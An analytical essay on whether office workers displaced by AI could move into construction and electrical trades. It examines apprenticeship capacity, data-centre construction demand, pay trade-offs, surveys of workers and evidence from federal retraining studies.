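Much building work does not need a licence. American construction firms employed about 930,000 labourers in 2025, compared with 600,000 electricians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction*. Labourers clear sites, carry materials, dig and help other trades, and usually learn the work on the job within weeks. Their median pay was $47,430, about $14,000 less than electricians in the industry earned. Solar panel installation usually takes months to learn, and installers' median pay was $51,860 in 2024.

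These jobs could take in recruits quickly, but many of them depend on the licensed trades. Suppose a set of housing projects needs 40 electricians and the region can find only 20. About half the projects would have to wait once they reached the wiring, and so would the labourers and plasterers due to work on them. The shortage of 20 electricians could hold up a hundred jobs or more. Each additional electrician could therefore open up work for several people without a licence.

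A government that wants to hire quickly should therefore favour work that needs few licensed people, such as insulating lofts, painting schools, clearing land and repairing pavements. If it wants to build power lines and blocks of flats, it has to start training workers years earlier. It could also have assistants pull cables and fix brackets while electricians only make and test the connections, although licensing rules limit this in many states.

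### Applicants, places and company schemes

Demand for electrical apprenticeships has risen, although employers often say that young people will not do skilled trades work. Ken Simonson, the chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, told Fortune that interest among younger generations was dwindling. But applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, according to the National Electrical Contractors Association, which says that this far exceeds the number of places. Some people apply to several programmes, so there were fewer than 120,000 applicants, but the programmes still turned many away.

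A scheme that persuaded more office workers to apply for apprenticeships without paying for more places would lengthen the queue and push out other applicants, which is a form of substitution. The limit is the number of employers willing to take on a beginner for four years. Employers are cautious because the projects that need electricians today may be over before the apprentice qualifies.

Technology companies have begun to pay for training, partly because they need data centres built. Meta has announced a $115 million programme with free courses, help with travel and housing, and guaranteed job offers on its own building sites. An earlier scheme to train people to install fibre-optic cable drew 35,000 applications in its first week. BlackRock, the investment company, committed $100 million to skilled trades training. Google gave money to the Electrical Training Alliance, which the union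 and the contractors run together. Fore puts the gift at $15 million and Snow at $10 million.

These are mostly promises and application counts, and few of the schemes are old enough to have produced qualified electricians. Assuming a cost of $10,000 per trainee, Meta's $115 million would pay for 11,500 people, most of them on short courses. The fibre scheme's 35,000 applicants in a week are more useful evidence, because they suggest that many people will apply for physical work when the training is free, short and leads to a job. However, nobody has reported how many of those applicants came from office jobs.

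Union training has a longer record. Membership of the electricians' union branch around Washington has doubled since 2018 to more than 14,700, growing about 9 percent a year, close to the fastest case in the example above. Some of the new members were probably electricians who moved from elsewhere or had worked for non-union firms, so the number of trained people rose by less. Midwest Technical Institute, a for-profit school, says that enrolment in its electrical courses rose more than fourfold in four years, but it is still only about 400 students. Most are in their mid to late twenties and have tried something else first, so they are fairly similar to the young people who now struggle to find office work.

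### How long will the data centres keep electricians busy?

Someone who starts an apprenticeship in early 2027 will qualify in 2031 or 2032. Fore cites a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that worldwide investment in data centres could reach $6.7 trillion by 2030, but the forecast does not cover what happens afterwards. Snow points out that this year's recruits may finish training just as the hardest phase of construction winds down.

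Most data-centre jobs, like most power-plant jobs, last only while companies keep building. If companies halved their spending on data centres, roughly half the crews would leave. The largest projects need up to 4,000 workers at the peak of construction, but the contract for the first site of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme, in Abilene, Texas, requires only 57 permanent full-time jobs.

Electricians went through a similar fall in the 2008 recession, when nearly one in four of the union's construction members were out of work. The construction workforce now depends less on housing than it did then, but much more on a handful of technology companies.

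If data-centre spending falls, other work should soften the effect on electricians, who can move to hospitals, power plants, car chargers, heat pumps and the electricity grid. A public programme could save its wiring projects for that time. This would also raise the share of its jobs that are additional, as long as the designs and permits were ready.

The boom in data centre construction gives displaced office workers some protection. If AI takes over a great deal of office work, its makers will probably earn enough to keep building, and if spending collapses because AI disappoints, fewer clerks will have lost their jobs. In the worst case, construction would stop while AI in existing data centres kept replacing people. This could happen if investors stopped funding new data centres or if companies learned to get more work out of each computer. A government cannot rule out either possibility,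 so it should not count on private data centres to employ the people whom AI displaces.

### Robots on building sites

Bowman, the apprentice in Virginia, thinks his job is safe for now because "AI hasn't found a way to turn the wrench yet". This is roughly true of wiring, but machines that print floor plans onto concrete, tie steel reinforcing bars, drill ceilings or lift solar panels into place have been on sale for several years. Each does one repetitive task, and people have to set it up, supply it and do the work it cannot reach.

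Official figures show no sign that such machines had changed the industry by 2024. Output per hour in American construction fell by 3.1 percent in 2021 and 7.0 percent in 2022, then rose by 2.4 percent in 2023 and 2.0 percent in 2024, which left it about 6 percent lower than in 2020. But these figures are two years old, and the AI that lets a robot interpret what it sees has improved a great deal since. They are therefore weak evidence of how much robots will have changed building sites by 2031, when the next apprentices qualify.

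Which work is automated first matters when choosing projects to subsidise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that wiring a new building is often simpler than maintaining an old one, because the cables are easier to reach. Robots should therefore do best in new buildings with long identical rows, such as data centres, and on solar farms, where crews repeat the same few steps thousands of times. Repairs in old houses will probably be automated last, since every wall is different and the electrician first has to work out how the existing wiring was done.

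Software can already take over more of electricians' desk work, such as estimating costs, checking drawings against the code and suggesting what is wrong with a faulty circuit. That could help beginners do more with less supervision, easing the tightest limit on training. It could equally let one experienced electrician direct several assistants, reducing the number of fully qualified people each project needs. Licensing rules would slow either change, because they specify who must do or supervise the work, however good the software is.

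## Can displaced office workers move into physical jobs?

Some displaced office workers could move into physical jobs, but few have done so. Clerks would often earn as much on a building site as they did in an office, but most clerks are women, and building firms hire few women for site work. Analysts and managers usually have the savings to retrain, but many who became electricians would never match their old salary. People who have not yet started an office career are the easiest to recruit.

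### Who the exposed workers are

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated 300 occupations, which cover 92 percent of the American workforce, by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. An occupation scores higher if its workers have more savings (not counting homes, cars and businesses), if a smaller share of them are 55 or over, if their skills resemble those of other large or growing occupations, and if they live where there are more jobs per square mile. Manning and Aguirre weight the four measures equally and rank the results, so a score of 30 means that the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 30 percent of American workers.

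They then compared these scores with each occupation's exposure to AI. Of the 34.7 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 23.9 million work in occupations that score above the median, while 3.3 million work in low-scoring occupations, mostly as clerks, administrative staff and assistants. The size of this low-scoring group is uncertain, since the January 2026 version of the study put it at 6.1 million, but most of the group held clerical jobs in both versions.

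That version also scores individual occupations. Marketing managers and web designers score 100, insurance claims clerks 30, general office clerks 22 and most secretaries 14. The exposed workers' advantage is largely financial, since exposure has a 0.59 correlation with savings and only 0.23 with transferable skills.

A high score means that someone is likely to find another job, but not necessarily a physical one. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, warn that the index works best for isolated layoffs. Payroll and reception work use many of the same skills as claims handling, but that won't help a claims clerk if AI shrinks all three occupations at once. The 23.9 million figure is therefore probably too optimistic for the large scenario of 15 million displaced workers.

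About 86 percent of the 6.1 million exposed workers with low scores were women. If the same share holds for the smaller group, it includes about 2.8 million women. Exposure is highest in well-paid occupations that require education beyond high school, so few exposed workers would lack the schooling to start an apprenticeship.

The two groups differ less by age. According to ZipRecruiter's *Unclogging the Pipeline*, 13.7 percent of trade workers are 60 or older, compared with 13.4 percent of other workers. Occupations more exposed to AI tend to have a slightly larger share of workers over 55.

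### What the switch does to pay

The table compares three office salaries with the pay of Nicholas Bowman, the apprentice electrician in Virginia. It assumes a four-year apprenticeship in which pay rises in equal yearly steps from $42,000 in the first year to $71,000 on qualifying. The middle salary is close to what workers from AI-exposed occupations earned before they entered federal training, which *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) puts at about $44,000 in 2010 prices, or roughly $66,000 today.

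| Old salary | First year of training | All four years of training | Each year after qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $2,000 more | $51,500 more | $31,000 more |
| $66,000 | $24,000 less | $52,500 less | $5,000 more |
| $90,000 | $48,000 less | $148,500 less | $19,000 less |

A claims clerk on $40,000 gains from the first year, while the analyst on $90,000 never breaks even. The worker on $66,000 would need ten and a half years as a qualified electrician to make up the loss. Someone who began training at 30 would break even at about 44, and someone who began at 50 would break even at about 64, close to retirement.

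These figures make the trade look better paid than it is nationally, because Virginia's data-centre boom has raised pay there. At the national median for electricians, $62,350, the worker on $66,000 would not break even either.

A displaced worker no longer has the old salary, so it is fairer to compare pay in a physical job with pay in the worker's next office job. In the research that Manning and Aguirre review, people who lose their jobs can earn less for more than a decade, and older workers lose more than twice as much as younger ones. One study found that wages fell by 20 percent for people with a bachelor's degree and by 3 percent for high school dropouts. A Swedish study instead found smaller losses for the better educated.

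If the worker on $66,000 could find only an office job paying 20 percent less, or $52,800, that job would pay almost the same over four years as the apprenticeship. After qualifying, the electrician would earn about $18,000 a year more than in the office job. The analyst would still lose $76,500 over the four years by choosing the apprenticeship over a $72,000 office job, and would earn slightly less afterwards. An apprenticeship therefore makes more sense for people whose office prospects have collapsed than for those who have taken a moderate pay cut.

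Displaced workers' later earnings also depend on whether the new job demands more skill or less. Neffke and colleagues, cited by Manning and Aguirre, found that those who moved to more demanding jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. An apprenticeship could be a step up for a clerk, but labouring, which people learn within weeks, would be a step down for most office workers. The jobs a scheme can fill fastest may therefore do the most lasting harm to workers' earnings, unless they lead to further training.

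Wangers (2026), in *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of This*, argues that advice to "learn a trade" ignores the financial cost and emotional difficulty of such a change. Wage insurance could reduce the financial cost. If it covered half the gap during training, the worker on $66,000 would receive $26,250 over four years, less than half of one year's pay in Khanna's proposed public jobs. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, cite a 2024 study of wage insurance for Americans who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It found that the insurance may have got people back to work sooner and raised their total long-run earnings.

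### Physical work, place and sex

Labourers lift, kneel and climb in all weathers, and building work injures and kills far more people than office work does. Some displaced workers could not do this work because of a bad back, a heart condition or pregnancy.

The trades have a similar share of over-60s to other work, but that is weak evidence that a 50-year-old office worker could cope with a physical job. A plumber still working at 62 has had decades to learn how to avoid injury and may now mostly supervise. ZipRecruiter suspects that many people leave the trades early because of the physical toll, since the trades have six workers aged 16 to 25 for every five aged 60 or over, compared with 5.5 for every five in other work. That difference is too small to show whether they do.

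Pew Research Center (2025) found that blue-collar workers are less satisfied with their jobs, and less attached to them, than other workers. Its definition of blue-collar also covers manual workers in shops, restaurants and farming, so the finding may not apply to electricians.

Location is a smaller obstacle than it was for laid-off miners or steelworkers, because clerical jobs are spread across the country. Exposed workers with low scores hold between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of jobs in nine out of ten American metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois. School repairs and home insulation could provide work in all these places. Data centres and solar farms are in far fewer places, and older workers are less likely to move after losing a job.

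The largest obstacle for clerical workers is probably that most are women, and women hold only a small share of skilled trades jobs in the United States. A scheme limited to construction would have to change that quickly to reach most displaced clerks. Federal training records suggest which jobs people choose when they have other options. Jacobs and Canedy found that after training, 16 percent of participants were truck drivers, 10 percent were registered or practical nurses, and 3 percent were medical assistants. They list no building trade among the most common jobs. A scheme that also paid for care work, as Casar's would, could take in many more clerks.

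### What office workers say they would do

Kickresume, a company that makes AI tools for job seekers, surveyed 1,003 people in June and July 2026, 517 of them office workers. Just over half of the office workers, and 46 percent of those in the United States, had considered leaving for manual work. Among those open to leaving, 43 percent named the expected drop in starting pay as the main barrier, the most common answer, and 17 percent named retraining from scratch. Ninety-six percent said they would switch if somebody covered their training and lost income.

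Kickresume asked office workers which hands-on career they would choose if they didn't have to take a pay cut. Agriculture was the choice of 31 percent, and only 11 percent chose construction. These answers probably overstate interest in the trades, because Kickresume surveyed people in its own user database, many of whom may already have been looking for a new job. Two-thirds of respondents were men, and three-quarters lived outside the United States. Of the 107 tradespeople in the survey, 79 percent had considered moving to an office job but were still in the trades, so considering a move doesn't reliably predict making one.

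The answers from unemployed people are more relevant to displaced workers. Half said they were open to retraining in a trade, and another quarter were already exploring it. Kickresume does not say how many unemployed people it surveyed.

Other surveys vary widely. *The blue-collar revolution isn't just for Gen Z* (Pringle, 2025) reports that 62 percent of white-collar workers told the job site FlexJobs they would switch to a trade for better stability and pay. Construction Dive's *60% of Gen Zers Will Pursue Skilled Trade Work This Year* (2026) reports that six in ten young people polled by a company that sells CV templates planned to look for trade work that year. A Harris poll the year before found that fewer than four in ten were interested.

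Stoller (2026) argues in *The status problem behind the skilled-trades gap* that trade jobs are hard to fill partly because of outdated perceptions. But in Kickresume's survey, only 7 percent of those open to leaving named social stigma as the main barrier, and 9 percent named losing their professional identity. People may underreport such worries, but a scheme would probably gain more from covering lost pay than from promoting the status of trade jobs.

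### How many people actually switch

Nobody has a good count of office workers who have moved into the trades because of AI. Professional Roofing's *Is the tide turning?* cites Wall Street Journal interviews with people who made the change. The interviews show that the move is possible, but not how common it is. Large data sets on related moves are more useful.

Career changes are common. Learning News' *AI hiring drives rise in career switching* reports that 38.5 percent of Americans who changed jobs in 2025 also changed job category, up from 35 percent in 2019, according to the workforce data company Revelio Labs. But people tend to move into work that uses skills they already have. For example, many new AI engineers and AI project coordinators came from research and data analysis.

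Displaced workers often return to their old industry or occupation. Jacobs and Canedy studied 23 million records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal programme for training and job-search help, covering roughly 2017 to 2023. Of the participants whose old and new jobs they could compare, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. These people could return because their industries were still hiring. If AI prevents people from returning to their old occupation, more will have to switch, but many will search for a long time before they accept that.

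The closest precedent for a planned move between industries is the shift from fossil fuels to clean energy. *Workers and the Green-Energy Transition* (Curtis, O'Kane and Park, 2023) uses online work profiles to follow the careers of about 130 million people. It classes jobs in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles as green, and jobs in fossil fuels and the most energy-intensive manufacturing as dirty.

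Of the workers who left a dirty job for a new one in 2021, 0.7 percent went to a green job, up from less than 0.1 percent before 2005. About 22 percent of all moves out of dirty jobs were into other dirty jobs. Only about 0.4 percent of the people who left a dirty job in 2018 had started a green one within two years, including those who did something else first.

The rate is low partly because there were few green jobs to move into. Fredriksson, using a government survey of occupations, also finds that few American jobs are green and that workers rarely move into them from fossil-fuel jobs. Fossil-fuel workers still had a better chance of getting a green job than most clerks would, because many already worked with machinery and politicians had promised for years to help them.

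Workers aged 55 to 64 were 38 percent less likely than those aged 25 to 34 to move from a dirty job to a green one. Workers without a bachelor's degree were also less likely to make the move, although the online profiles over-represent managers and people with more education.

Most people entering green jobs came from outside green work, and many had been sales managers, software developers or marketing managers. Curtis and colleagues count everyone at the leading solar and wind companies and at electric-car makers such as Tesla as having a green job, so a marketing manager who takes a desk job at Tesla is included. The data therefore show that these companies hire office workers, but provide little evidence on whether those workers would install panels.

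### Does retraining pay off?

Hyman and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence. They used records from the same federal programme for 2012 to 2023 to compare people who received occupational training with people who received only help with job searching. They matched each trainee with someone who left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and a similarly exposed occupation. The matching also took account of age, sex, education, benefits and location. Records were complete for about 108,000 of more than 1.6 million periods of training.

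Trainees from occupations exposed to AI earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the workers they were matched with over the nine months after leaving the programme, a gain of about 14 percent in annual pay. This gain was about 25 percent smaller than for trainees from less exposed occupations. Exposed trainees who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than exposed trainees as a whole.

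Hyman and colleagues have since extended the data to 2024, and the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into occupations less exposed to AI. This supports the idea behind a jobs scheme, since people seem to do better by leaving AI-exposed work than by pursuing it.

But the gains came mostly in years when employers were struggling to find staff, and mass displacement would mean many more applicants for each job. Earlier research cited in the study suggests that training helps more in weak labour markets, so it is unclear how the gains would change. The matching also cannot account for motivation, and people who commit to months of training may be more determined than those who don't. Karen Ni, one of the economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the results come from lower-income workers and that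 people should not generalise from them, so they are more relevant to claims clerks than to analysts.

Jacobs and Canedy are more sceptical. They based half of each trainee's score on the change in wages and half on whether the new job was less routine. Most of the successes came from higher pay. More than three-quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but only 39 percent moved to jobs with fewer routine mental tasks, and 29 percent to jobs with fewer routine manual ones. Many people enter training just after a fall in earnings, so some of the pay gain would have happened without it. The scores also leave out people who never found work, which makes the results look better.

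The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A call-centre worker who moves to a warehouse is no longer exposed to language models, which Hyman and colleagues would count as progress. But the new job may be just as routine, and robots could replace the worker later, so Jacobs and Canedy would count no gain except any increase in pay.

Apprenticeships did best in Jacobs and Canedy's comparison. Some of this success reflects whom employers chose as apprentices, but apprentices also have a job while they train, so they don't risk qualifying for work that doesn't exist. In 2023–24 fewer than 5 percent of the programme's participants received any training, and only about 2 percent of that training involved an apprenticeship. Most participants got advice and help with job searching.

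Funding for training is also small. About 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. That might pay for a short course, but it is less than six weeks of the pay lost by the worker on $66,000. Earlier randomised trials of federal training found no significant gains in employment or earnings. A scheme offering little more than vouchers would probably disappoint.

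### Starting in a trade instead of switching to one

The strongest case for optimism is that many people may never need to switch from office work to physical work. The payroll data show AI's possible effects mainly among people aged 22 to 25, who have little office experience or salary to lose. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that the number of registered apprentices aged 24 or younger rose by 20 percent from 2022 to 2024. In the study of green jobs, 26.7 percent of entrants were in their first job. If most recruits come straight from school or college, a trade can grow without recruiting office workers.

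AI is probably only one reason for the rise in apprentices, since data-centre pay and the cost of college also encourage people to learn a trade. Yoder notes that there is little research on how many people are retraining because of AI. Young people who want to avoid AI can also choose other work, such as teaching. Enrolment at Teach for America, which places graduates in schools, rose by 43 percent from 2022 to 2025, and one teacher Yoder interviewed had left a career in marketing partly because AI could do so much of the work. In Kickresume's survey, 84 percent of students still wanted an office career.

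More young applicants would also make it harder for displaced workers to get apprenticeships. Electrical apprenticeships already turn people away, and an employer choosing between a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old former clerk may prefer the one with more working years ahead. If the government paid only for extra places, it could help young people without moving many displaced workers into the trade.

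### Technicians and the offices of building firms

Technical office workers may find it easier to move into technician jobs, which combine physical work with computers. A laid-off IT support worker already knows much of what a data-centre technician does, such as replacing faulty servers and tracing network faults. Revelio Labs (2026) lists data-centre technician among the five roles that attract the most career changers. The recruitment firm Randstad analysed more than 50 million job adverts and found that demand for robotics technicians has more than doubled since late 2022 (Fortune, 2026). Over the same period, demand rose by 67 percent for heating and ventilation engineers and by 30 percent for construction roles.

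Such growth rates can start from a small base, and not every advert leads to a hire. Data centres need few permanent staff once built. Technician work is a good option for some IT staff, but it is unlikely to employ large numbers of secretaries.

Construction firms also employ office workers, whose share of the industry's workforce has grown. NAHB's *Construction Workforce Shifts* (2026) shows that the trades fell from 71 percent of the construction workforce in 2005 to less than 59 percent in 2024. That year, 7.1 million of the 12.1 million workers were in the trades, 1.4 million fewer than at the 2006 peak. Over roughly the same period, the number of managers and business staff rose from 1.2 million to 2 million, or about 42,000 a year. The share of workers in computing, engineering and science more than doubled.

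These jobs could suit a displaced project manager or accountant, who would need to learn the industry but not a trade. They would suit a clerk less well, because the growth NAHB describes is in management and technical work. Hiring more tradespeople would also create some office work, because every extra crew needs someone to order materials, schedule inspections and pay wages.

AI may also shrink office work at construction firms, because ordering, scheduling and payroll for a builder are much like the same tasks at an insurer. Jobs that mix desk work with time on site, such as supervising crews or inspecting finished wiring, should last longer, but they usually go to people who have already worked in a trade.
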